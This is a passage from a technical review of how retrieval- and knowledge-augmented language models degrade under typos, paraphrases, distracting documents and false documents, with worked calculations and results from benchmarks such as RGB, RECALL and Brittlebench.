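$$\Delta=(S_{\text{with, clean}}-S_{\text{with, noisy}})-(S_{\text{without, clean}}-S_{\text{without, noisy}})$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, adding knowledge made the system less robust. A value near zero means the system is about as fragile as its backbone, as expected under the "defect inheritance" that worried the February researchers. A negative value means the knowledge helped the system handle noise.

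The first loss here is 7.3 points, so $\Delta$ would be zero if BART alone scored 29.2 on the noisy conversations. A higher score would mean that the graph had made the system more fragile. The system with the graph would still give better replies as long as BART alone scored below 31.6. Above that, users with noisy input would be better off without the graph. Measuring the loss as a share of the clean score instead of in points would move the first threshold from 29.2 to 29.7, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

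Both systems must receive the same noisy dialogues, and the graph should stay intact, or the effects of damage to the conversation and to the graph couldn't be separated. Both also need the same training dialogues, and each needs several training runs because two runs of the same model can differ by a point or so by chance. Running the version with knowledge twice would be useful, once with the correct triples supplied and once with the system looking them up from the noisy text. The difference between the scores would show how much of the loss came from failed lookups.

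Wang and colleagues' results don't show how a chat model with a knowledge graph would behave, because they used BART, which is far smaller than ChatGPT and had to be trained for the task. The same experiment would be simpler with a chat model, which can read triples or retrieved documents in its prompt, so all four scores could come from one unchanged model. With 1,000 factual questions and accuracies around 80%, the margin of error on $\Delta$ would be about 5 percentage points if the four sets of answers were independent. It would probably be smaller, because all four sets would answer the same questions.

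## Why added knowledge can make a robust model fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to give a chat model outside knowledge. A retriever searches a collection for the documents most closely related to the user's question, and the language model reads them along with the question. Good documents can help the system answer questions that the language model would get wrong on its own, but the system can also fail on questions the model would have answered correctly without retrieval.

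Suppose someone asks "When was Jane Austin born?" and the backbone, on its own, would recognise the novelist despite the typo and answer 1775. Added knowledge could still lead to a wrong answer in several ways:

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Misdirected search | The retriever matches "Austin" and returns pages about the city in Texas. |
| Distraction | The retriever also returns a page about Austen's sister Cassandra, and the model gives the sister's year of birth. |
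| False material | The retriever returns a page that wrongly says 1785, and the model repeats it. |
| Further training | The developers trained the backbone on facts about authors, which made it worse at reading misspelled names. |

A system with a knowledge graph has similar weaknesses. It has to match the name in the question to an entry in the graph, a step called entity linking, and it may match "Austin" to the wrong entry.

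Irrelevant or false documents can also spoil the answer to a correctly typed question, so an experiment with false documents doesn't by itself show that a system handles typos badly. But a typo may cause the search to return irrelevant pages, which may then distract the model.

### A hypothetical calculation

Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the retriever finds a document containing the answer. Let $h$ be the system's accuracy when it does, and $m$ its accuracy when it doesn't. The accuracy of the whole system is then

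$$\text{Acc}=r\,h+(1-r)\,m$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Clean question | Question with a typo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the backbone alone | 70% | 69% |
| Retriever finds the right document ($r$) | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy with the right document ($h$) | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy without it ($m$) | 40% | 40% |
| **Accuracy of the whole system** | **89.5%** | **73.0%** |

The last row is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 for the clean question and 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 for the misspelled one.

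The typo costs the backbone 1 point and the whole system 16.5 points, although the language model reads misspelled words as well as it ever did. If $r'$ is the retriever's success rate with the typo, the loss is

$$(r-r')(h-m)=0.30\times0.55=0.165$$

The loss therefore depends on how many documents the typo makes the retriever miss and how much each would have improved the model's answers.

The system is much less robust than its backbone here, but it still scores higher on misspelled questions, 73% against 69%. Users who make typos would be better off without the retriever only if its success rate fell below about 53%.

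The example assumes that irrelevant documents do harm: the model answers only 40% of questions correctly with them, compared with 70% with no documents. If the model could ignore irrelevant documents and rely on its own knowledge, the system would score 92.5% on clean questions and 84.6% on misspelled ones. Misspelling would still lower the score by about 8 points, so this ability would not completely solve the problem.

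### Irrelevant documents

Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how far irrelevant documents distract ChatGPT and five smaller models. They built their benchmark, RGB, from recent news so that the models would be unlikely to know the answers already. Each question came with five documents, and the researchers varied how many of them lacked the answer. Those documents were still on a related subject, such as the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature for a question about the 2022 prize. These are the accuracies on the English questions, in per cent:

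| Irrelevant documents out of five | ChatGPT | ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3 | 91.3 |
| 1 | 94.7 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 77.3 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 57.3 |

ChatGPT lost only 6 points when three of the five documents were irrelevant, then another 14 when a fourth was. Distraction may not explain the whole loss, because each irrelevant document replaced one that contained the answer. With four irrelevant documents, the answer appears in one document instead of five, and if that document states it obscurely, the model can't find a clearer statement in the others. Testing the model with only that document would have shown how much of the loss came from the other four.

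Some of the errors do look like distraction. When asked for the name of Apple's headset, ChatGLM2-6B was given one document with the name Vision Pro and others with an earlier prediction, "Apple Reality Pro", and it answered with the predicted name. Questions with two parts were harder still, and ChatGPT got 55% of them right without irrelevant documents and 34% when two in five documents were irrelevant.

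Park and Lee's *Toward Robust RALMs* (December 2024) tested retrieval-augmented language models (RALMs) by adding one document and removing none, which avoided the problem of missing good documents. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly with five retrieved documents, inserted another document, and measured the share of answers that stayed correct. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the standard attack success rate.

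To make the extra document distracting, they had a language model write a sentence that answered the question, replace its names with related ones and expand the result into a passage. For a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, the passage was about Jesse Douglas, who received one of the first Fields Medals in mathematics. On answerable items from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o-mini kept 90.9% of its correct answers with a distracting document added and 97.3% with a random one. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 kept 91.5% and 96.8%, while the much smaller Gemma kept 78.5% and 90.8%.

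A related passage therefore does more damage than an unrelated one, as Shi and colleagues had found with sentences added to arithmetic problems. These passages were written to distract, but ordinary search results had a similar effect. For five of the seven models, adding the next document in the retriever's ranking overturned more correct NQ answers than adding a random one. Accuracy would fall by less than these figures suggest, because Park and Lee did not count wrong answers that the extra document corrected.

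Both studies also tested what happens when the search fails completely. ChatGPT was given five irrelevant documents in RGB and told to say so if the answer was missing, but it declined to answer no more than 45% of the English questions. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "unanswerable" for 44% of such NQ questions, gave a wrong answer to 54% and the true answer to 2%. That 2% is a poor estimate of $m$ in the formula above, because Park and Lee had told the model to report that the documents lacked the answer. The 54% is more worrying for a system whose retriever fails on typos, since users would mostly get a wrong answer instead of a request to rephrase.

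### False documents

To test how ChatGPT handles false information, Chen and colleagues had it produce questions it could already answer, found documents about them and changed the answers in the documents by hand. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents and 9% with the altered ones. The researchers had stated in the prompt that the documents might contain errors, but ChatGPT reported an error for only about 8% of the questions.

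Whether this is a failure of the model is debatable. Chen and colleagues point out that retrieval is based on the assumption that the model lacks the knowledge and should rely on the documents. If a country has elected a new president since the model was trained, users want the model to follow the document. A model that always kept its original answer would score 89% on this test but gain nothing from retrieval. Still, the result shows that the system's accuracy depended almost entirely on the documents, even for facts the backbone had already learned.

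Qian, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *"Merge Conflicts!" Exploring the Impacts of External Distractors to Parametric Knowledge Graphs*, studied less direct interference. They asked GPT-3.5 and MPT-7B, an open model, linked questions such as which city is a country's capital, who was that city's mayor in 2020 and where that person was born. They recorded the answers each model gave repeatedly. Then they began a conversation with a distracting statement, asked a chain of two to four of these questions and checked whether the final answer had changed.

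When the statement directly contradicted one of the model's answers, GPT-3.5 reached its original final answer in 42.9% of chains and MPT-7B in 35.7%. With statements about a different subject, which should have had no effect, the figures were 67.6% and 54.2%. In one example, GPT-3.5 read that the United States established diplomatic relations with Turkey in 1947, then answered 1947 when asked when China had done so. The main results include no chains without a distracting statement, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation in the models' replies. For GPT-3.5, the gap of about 25 percentage points between contradictory and unrelated statements is better evidence of an effect.

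Refusals also counted as changed answers. GPT-3.5 kept its final answer in 55.9% of chains when the false statement named a plausible answer of the right type, such as another city, and in 58.5% when it named something absurd, such as an elephant. But when an absurd statement changed the answer, GPT-3.5 usually declined to answer. It gave a different answer in about 27% of all chains with plausible statements and about 13% with absurd ones. Retrieved errors are usually plausible, so the 27% figure is more relevant.

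In *RECALL*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, four open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a historical event or a scientific term. The researchers gave them a correct paragraph, no paragraph, a paragraph containing the wrong answer, or one with errors elsewhere. These are the results for Llama 2 on historical events:

| Text supplied | Accuracy (%) |
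|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Correct paragraph | 97 |
| Paragraph with the wrong answer | 13 |
| Paragraph with errors that don't affect the answer | 94 |

When given a paragraph containing the wrong answer, Llama 2 changed 85% of the answers it had got right without one. The other three models changed between 81% and 85%. For scientific terms, the range was 56% to 69%. The researchers suggest that the altered scientific paragraphs were less convincing because the changes often contradicted the rest of the text.

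With two options, though, many of the answers the models got right without the false text must have been right by chance. Llama 2 would score 62% if it could reliably answer 24% of the questions and picked at random on the rest. On that assumption, the false text must have overturned about three fifths of the reliable answers, even if it also overturned every answer that was right by chance.

The last row of the table shows that a paragraph with several false statements was still far more useful than no paragraph, as long as the passage with the answer was intact. Telling the models to trust their own knowledge when the text conflicted with it raised their average accuracy from 14% to 17% on paragraphs with wrong answers. But it lowered their accuracy from 91% to 87% on paragraphs with harmless errors, because the models also relied less on correct statements.

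Park and Lee's test of false material is milder because the false passage appears among retrieved documents that may contain the right answer. GPT-4o-mini kept 75% of its correct NQ answers, switched to the false answer in 16% of cases and gave some other reply in 9%. On TriviaQA questions, it kept 82%. Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 2 kept 76% of its correct NQ answers with 7 billion parameters and 74% with 70 billion.

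GPT-4o-mini's losses in Park and Lee's test are far smaller than ChatGPT's in RGB, but the newer model may not be the reason. In Park and Lee's test, the other documents could outweigh the false one, while the RGB questions came with documents that the researchers had altered. Testing both models on the same mixture of true and false documents would show how much the model matters.

### Further training

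Developers can also add knowledge by training the backbone to use facts from a knowledge graph. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether several such systems actually use those facts by replacing the facts that matched each text with random facts from the graph, during both training and testing.

Replacing matched facts with random ones made almost no difference to the scores. In assigning types to the entities in a sentence, ERNIE, a model built on BERT, scored an F1 of 75.3 with matched facts, 75.4 with random facts and 75.1 with random numbers in place of facts. BERT without added knowledge scored 73.6. On questions about passages, LUKE, another model with added knowledge, scored 92.3 with matched facts and 92.4 with random ones. Fu and colleagues found similar results across twelve datasets and suggest that the added material acted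 like noise in training, which can improve a model slightly.

The experiment doesn't establish that entity-linking errors caused by typos hardly matter. They should hardly matter to a model that ignores the facts, as a model trained on random facts may have learned to do. But a model trained on matched facts may have learned to rely on them, and could do badly if it suddenly received the wrong ones. To test that, researchers would have to train the model with the correct graph and change the graph afterwards. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) does this for question-answering systems built on BERT, altering every link in the graph.

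Fu and colleagues then switched to a smaller and cleaner source of knowledge, which contains facts such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and that a cat is an animal. With this source, the choice of facts did affect the results. On a task of identifying the relation between two entities, the model's F1 was 87.3 with matched facts and 83.4 with random ones, while the published score for BERT without added knowledge was 84.9. Matched facts therefore raised the score by 2.4 points, and random ones lowered it by 1.5. The hypothetical calculation involves the same trade-off, because the system can miss a document that would have helped it.

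None of these experiments used misspelled or reworded text, so they don't show that training on facts makes a backbone less robust. It could, since Gupta and colleagues made RoBERTa worse at handling typos by training it further on altered numbers. But that training taught the model a different skill, and training on facts could have a smaller effect or none.

### Misspelled questions

The 2023 and 2024 experiments changed the documents and left the question alone. In 2025, several groups changed the question.

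Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, added spelling mistakes, neighbouring keys and look-alike characters to questions from six datasets. They paired a retriever called BGE with two language models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Their scores are averages over a mixture of clean and damaged questions:

| Share of questions damaged | F1 of standard RAG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41.8 |
| 20% | 38.0 |
| 40% | 34.4 |

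The 7-point fall understates the effect of damaging a question, because most of the questions in the last row are still clean. If those kept their average of 41.8, the damaged questions must have scored about 23. The middle row gives almost the same figure, which suggests that the estimate is sound. Damaging a question therefore cut the score nearly in half. However, the program selected each word with a probability of 30%, or about three words in a nine-word question, which is more than most people would mistype.

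Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of typos on search from their effect on reading. They gave the language model the damaged question with documents found using the clean one, and then the clean question with documents found using the damaged one. Both combinations did better than using the damaged question throughout and worse than using the clean question throughout. Typos therefore did harm at both stages, at least for these two models.

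Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the two stages in more detail in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard in 10% or 25% of a question's words, and had GPT-4o pad questions with redundant information. The table gives the percentage of relevant documents that appeared in the first five results. BGE compares texts using lists of numbers that represent their meaning, while BM25, an older method, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight.

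| Questions | Retriever | Clean | 10% typos | 25% typos | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | BGE | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 55.1 |
| NQ | BM25 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.6 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 62.9 | 47.8 | 66.9 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 41.9 | 44.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | BGE | 36.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 33.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | BM25 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 25.0 |

On NQ, where questions average about nine words, a typo in roughly one word per question made BGE miss more than a fifth of the documents it would otherwise have found. With the hypothetical example's invented accuracies, a 14.6-point fall in retrieval would lower answer accuracy by 8 points, and the 30.2-point fall with more typos would lower it by about 17.

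Perçin and colleagues' conclusion that word-matching retrievers such as BM25 are more robust to typos depends on how the loss is measured. It holds on NQ and HotpotQA when the loss is measured in percentage points, but BM25 starts from a lower score there. With 10% typos, BM25 loses a larger share of its clean score than BGE does on NQ (28% against 23%) and BioASQ (21% against 16%), and only a slightly smaller share on HotpotQA. The evidence that padding hurts BM25 is much clearer, since every redundant word is another word to match.

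HotpotQA questions are longer, and BGE lost a smaller share of its score on them. This fits an observation in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) that a single altered fragment matters more in a short, keyword-like query than in a long one, where other words carry some of the same information. For example, "Jane Austin born" gives a retriever much less information about who is meant than a sentence that also mentions *Emma*.

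To find out which stage caused wrong answers, Perçin and colleagues correlated changes in the final answers with changes at each stage. For BGE with Llama 3.1-8B on NQ, with 25% typos, the correlation was 0.40 with changes in retrieval, 0.16 with changes in the model's answers without documents, and 0.03 with changes in its answers when it had the correct documents. Retrieval was therefore the main identifiable cause, though a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Padding the biomedical questions produced the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.05 for retrieval and 0.35 for reading the correct documents. The retriever still found the documents, but the model used them less well.

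Perçin and colleagues ran the language models with and without retrieval, on both clean and perturbed questions. That design allows the kind of two-by-two comparison missing from the DuConv test, but they present these answer scores as graphs and don't calculate whether typos lowered the full system's scores more than the backbone's. According to *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), another 2025 study, by a different Cao and colleagues, did make the comparison and found that RAG systems were more sensitive to variations in language than the same kind of model alone. *RARE* gives no figures for this result, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

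Their own benchmark has 48,322 questions about finance, economics and policy. They report that generators of every size were least robust to changes in the documents, and that some mid-sized models did better than larger ones. The scores for perturbed questions and perturbed documents measure rather different abilities, so these results don't show that typos are a minor problem. In the question test, the system always receives the correct document, so a typo can't misdirect the search. The document test includes some documents with the answer removed, and a model that doesn't know the answer counts as not robust if it guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer.

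### When imperfect knowledge still helps

Perçin and colleagues found, surprisingly, that documents can make a model more robust to typos. When answering from memory, their 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models did much worse if the questions were misspelled. With the correct documents in the prompt, they mostly recovered, especially at the lower rate of typos. One likely reason is that the document contains the correct spelling, so a model that reads "Jane Austin" next to a biography of Jane Austen doesn't have to work out who the user meant.

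The backbone in the hypothetical example lost only 1 point to a typo, but these small models evidently lost much more. For them, the effect of adding knowledge depends on whether the documents the retriever still finds help more than its misses hurt.

Very light noise may hardly affect retrieval. *RAFT* (2026), which presents a system for troubleshooting technical problems, includes a test that swapped neighbouring letters in 2% of the words with five or more letters. An ordinary retrieval system found the right earlier case 0.2 points less often when a problem was 30% of the way to a solution, and 0.3 points more often at 60%. At that rate, a short question would usually contain no typo. These queries also included a report and a series of updates, and they evidently contained plenty of spare information, since removing 40% of the updates lowered the success rate by only about 1 point. The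 result is reassuring for long support conversations but is weak evidence about five-word searches.

Giving models a knowledge graph reduced hallucination on OKGQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions presented at ACL 2025, even when part of the graph was contaminated. In the DuConv test, by contrast, BART did worse with a damaged graph than with none. Large chat models may be better than BART at ignoring nonsensical triples, but the tasks and the type of damage also differed between the tests.

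Dai and colleagues likewise found that language models coped well with messy triples, but larger models were more susceptible to noise in the part of the graph they received. Larger models may follow the supplied material more closely, which would help when the graph is good but do harm when it is bad, even though one might expect them to know more and so notice more errors. Llama 2's results with false documents also give no reason to assume that a larger model solves the problem.

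These findings are compatible with the failures in RGB and *RECALL*. A graph with some false triples can improve answers on average while causing errors on the questions where a false triple is relevant. In *RECALL*, an error in the answer given in a paragraph lowered Llama 2's score by 84 points, while errors elsewhere in the paragraph lowered it by only 3.

### How far this applies to current models

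Misdirected search is the failure most likely to still be a problem. The 2025 measurements used widely available retrievers, and replacing the language model that reads the results does not improve the search. A better model can help only if it also writes or corrects the search query, or detects useless results and searches again. The effect on final answers is less certain, because QE-RAG and the study by Perçin and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may misinterpret typos that a stronger model would handle correctly.

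The largest effects of distracting and false material were measured in ChatGPT and small open models from 2023. GPT-4o-mini and models with 70 billion parameters or more showed the same weaknesses in a 2024 test where only one document was bad. None of the answer scores quoted here comes from a model released after 2024, so the size of the effect in the strongest models of 2026 is unknown. It is unlikely to be zero, because documents can correct a model's outdated knowledge only if they can override its memory, and the model can't always detect which of the two is wrong.

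The evidence on further training comes from systems built on BERT and related models, and it mostly indicates that those systems did not use the added facts. These studies did not test whether such training makes a modern chat model worse at reading noisy text.

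## 2024 to 2026: whether newer models degrade less

There is little evidence that typos degrade the performance of 2025 and 2026 models less than they degraded ChatGPT's in 2023. This is surprising because the newer models are far more capable, and a model that understands a question better should have less trouble with a misspelled word in it. The evidence on rewording is more encouraging.

### Brittlebench

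The broadest recent test is *Brittlebench*, which Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) released in March and revised in October. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Six of their eight benchmarks are multiple choice, including MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In the other two, the model writes a program (HumanEval) or solves a school mathematics problem (GSM8K). *Brittlebench* mostly alters the questions, whereas the PromptBench scores of June 2023 came from altered instructions.

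There are 15 perturbations in four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing common words such as "of", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added material: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

The table gives the average points lost across the six multiple-choice benchmarks when prompts contain no worked examples. It covers only the paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote without special rules.

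| Model | Clean score | Typos | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | -0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.5 | -2.1 |
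| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | -3.2 |

Typos lowered every model's accuracy by at least 4 points, while paraphrases barely lowered it for any model except GPT-5. The questions with typos were still answerable. A language-model judge, whose verdicts matched those of human experts 94% of the time, found that only 5 of 2,400 questions with word-level damage had lost necessary information. But the typo test was severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being altered and few users mistype that often. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the researchers increased the number of typos, so ordinary typing should lower it less than the table suggests.

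GPT-5's results look odd. It lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points on ten of the fifteen perturbations, including a space next to a punctuation mark, which lowered no other model's score by more than about 1 point. Because these losses hardly depend on the perturbation, they may have another cause, such as a difference between the runs or replies in the wrong format. This is a guess, and it would also have to fit the result for padding, which barely affected GPT-5. But if about 4 points of each loss had such a cause, GPT-5 would have lost around 5 points to typos, close to Claude's figure. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and both commercial models scored below Qwen3-32B on clean questions, so this set-up evidently did not show their best performance.

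The loss of up to about 21% reported in the abstract appears to be the 21.6 points, half of its clean score, that Llama 3.1 8B lost to the quotation-mark change. With worked examples in the prompt, the same change reduced this model's score from 33% to 11%. That is well below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, as Vicuna did in 2023.

Some otherwise harmless perturbations also become harmful in programming tasks. Word-level changes reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval from 48% to 2%, largely because models copied the damaged words into their programs. A variable called "numbe r" makes a program fail even if its logic is right. On GSM8K, word-level changes lowered Llama's score by only 3 points, but lowered Qwen3-32B's by 15.

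### Wording and difficulty as sources of variance

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard for it or because of the way someone has written it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by asking each question in many versions. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly. The total variance of its right and wrong answers is then

$$V=\underbrace{\text{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

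A question adds the most to the second term when the model gets half of its versions right, and nothing when the model gets all or none of them right. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total, and it was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

These shares measure how much of the remaining variation in a model's results comes from wording, not how often wording will cause a wrong answer. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always fails 10, and gets the other 10 right half the time. Its brittleness score is 20%. A second model always answers 95 correctly and gets the other 5 right half the time. It is more accurate and changes its answers on half as many questions, but its score is 51% because it has no consistent failures to add to the total variation.

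Wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers suggest that many models are similarly competent on these benchmarks, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. This is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA, which is hard for small models, because a model that is nearly guessing will also change its answers a lot when the wording changes.

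They ran each version only once, so the second term also includes any randomness in the replies. They acknowledge this and treat the term as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### How far the rankings move

Applying one perturbation to one benchmark changed the order of the six open-weight models 63% of the time. A change can be as small as two neighbouring models swapping places, so the rank correlation gives a better idea of its size. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and 0.94 if one neighbouring pair swaps. Without worked examples, it averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for line breaks.

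Averaging over benchmarks removes most of these changes in ranking. On the six-benchmark averages, none of the six word-level perturbations changes the order of the open-weight models. Six of the other nine perturbations do, but each swaps only one neighbouring pair. Someone choosing between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B can safely ignore typos, but someone choosing between two similar models on one benchmark can't be sure that different punctuation wouldn't change the winner. Repeated runs of the clean questions would have shown how many of these swaps happen without any perturbation.

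### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how evaluators score answers. A common method counts the option the model rates most probable as its answer, without checking a written reply. Sclar and colleagues used this method when they tested LLaMA-2-7B with different layouts. Other methods search the reply for a fixed pattern and miss correct answers in another form.

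They had seven models answer questions from six benchmarks using 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instruction and the format of the options. They then compared the usual scoring with the verdicts of a language model that read each reply and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the usual scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, but twelve scores that far apart could not have so small a standard deviation, so 1.7 is more likely.)

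The rankings also became steadier. These are the average rank correlations between templates for the same four open models:

| Benchmark | Scored by option probabilities | Scored by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On a mathematics benchmark where the automatic scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 whether the scoring program or the judge marked the answers. This supports the argument, since a careful scoring program removed the problem just as well as the judge did.

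The argument holds for average accuracy under different templates, but less well for individual answers. Human annotators checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of the questions the answer was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. Hua and colleagues regard this as high, but changing the template still changed the result for more than a quarter of the questions, and for nearly half of those from GPQA. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes if the gains and losses cancel. With a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA, the rankings can also change considerably.

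Some of those changes could be random, so a fair test compares rewording a question with asking it again unchanged. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) does this for four models on three sets of questions, with seven wordings of each question and five replies to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two replies differed in correctness more often when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for reworded questions and 6.6% for repeated ones. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates the same two effects in tests of risky behaviour, and calls them sampling stability and perturbation stability.

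*Measured or Real?* (2026) adds that results from a single prompt don't reliably show which questions are hard for a model. It tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, using 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of examples. A reliability of 1 would mean that the same questions were hard under every combination. The reliability of results from a single combination ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 across models, even though some models were accurate overall.

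Hua and colleagues did not test typos, and their argument only partly applies to Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues let the model write freely but read only the option letter in a marked answer field, so a model that understood the question could still lose credit. This probably explains some of the damage from padding. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, they left out questions where they could not extract an answer. Typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss that unreadable answers can't explain. This loss is smaller than the 4 to 6 points in the main results. Pooling the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight, may account for part of the difference.

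### How a typo changes the tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, that a language model receives, always the same way for the same text. A common word such as "flight" is usually a single token. A tokenizer with no entry for "flite" splits it into shorter pieces, perhaps "fl" and "ite", as BERT's did with "WOULD".

A typo thus changes both the spelling and the tokens. To separate these effects, Jain, Day and Can (2026) kept the text the same and changed only how it was split into tokens, which they call retokenization. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* gives the example of "probable", which a model normally receives as one token but can also receive as "prob" and "able". Developers usually train a model on only one way of splitting each text, so there is little reason to expect it to handle others well.

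The researchers followed OLMo-2 7B, an open model, through its training. For each prompt they compared the model's internal state after the usual cuts, $h^{0}_{\ell}$, with its state after unusual ones, $h^{\mu}_{\ell}$, at each layer $\ell$ of the network:

$$x^{\mu}_{\ell}=h^{\mu}_{\ell}-h^{0}_{\ell}$$

If the model ignored the cuts completely, $x$ would be zero. As training went on, the average displacement shrank in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The model had therefore learned to treat different fragments of a word as roughly the same, but some of the difference remained when it chose its output.

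That remaining difference affected OLMo-2's answers. On HumanEval, the model failed more often when text was split into tokens in an unusual way than in the usual way, at every stage of training. Both failure rates fell together during training, with a large drop when instruction tuning began. The model seems to have become more tolerant of unusual tokenization as it became more capable in general.

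Prompts with typos produced better results than correctly spelled prompts split into tokens in unusual ways. This suggests that unfamiliar tokens can hurt performance even when the spelling is correct. However, the two changes may have differed in strength, and the retokenized prompts usually contained more tokens.

### Swapped letters and reasoning

Multi-step problems give a model more chances to go wrong after it misreads something. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with GSM8K and three benchmarks of reading and common sense. (This is Jiaqian Zhu, not Kaijie Zhu of PromptBench.) They made a single typo in 10% of the words, either hitting a neighbouring key ("expkains") or swapping two letters ("meltde"). For comparison, they added fillers such as "um", which had almost no effect on the open models.

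Swapping letters in GSM8K problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 70% when it reasoned step by step. This test had only 100 problems, but a 20-point drop is too large to attribute to chance. The next table shows results when the prompt didn't specifically ask for step-by-step reasoning. The commercial models answered 100 items per benchmark and the open models 1,000. GPT-5.4 has a setting for how much it reasons before replying, and the researchers tested it with no reasoning and with a high amount.

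| Model | Average, clean (%) | Average, wrong keys | Average, swapped letters | GSM8K, clean → swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 97 → 82 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 96 → 73 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 85 → 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 | 84.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 69.8 → 42.0 |

GPT-4o scored 85% on clean GSM8K problems here, but 42% in another run where the researchers asked for a direct answer. In that run, its score rose to 50% with wrong keys, which shows how much results can vary with 100 problems.

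Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile, because its average loss from wrong-key typos was 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. The difference is only about one and a half times its standard error if the scores are independent. On one benchmark, PIQA, the model lost more without reasoning (16 points) than with it (8 points). In Brittlebench, written-out reasoning slightly reduced Claude's loss, from 2.8 points to 2.4. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that reasoning makes typos much more harmful or that it eliminates the harm.

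The GSM8K figures have a more serious weakness: the typos could also affect numbers. If "15 apples" becomes "51 apples", the right answer changes. Among problems that the four open models had solved without typos, swapped characters caused a wrong answer 77% of the time if they affected a number and 33% of the time if they didn't. Brittlebench protected mathematical expressions from such changes.

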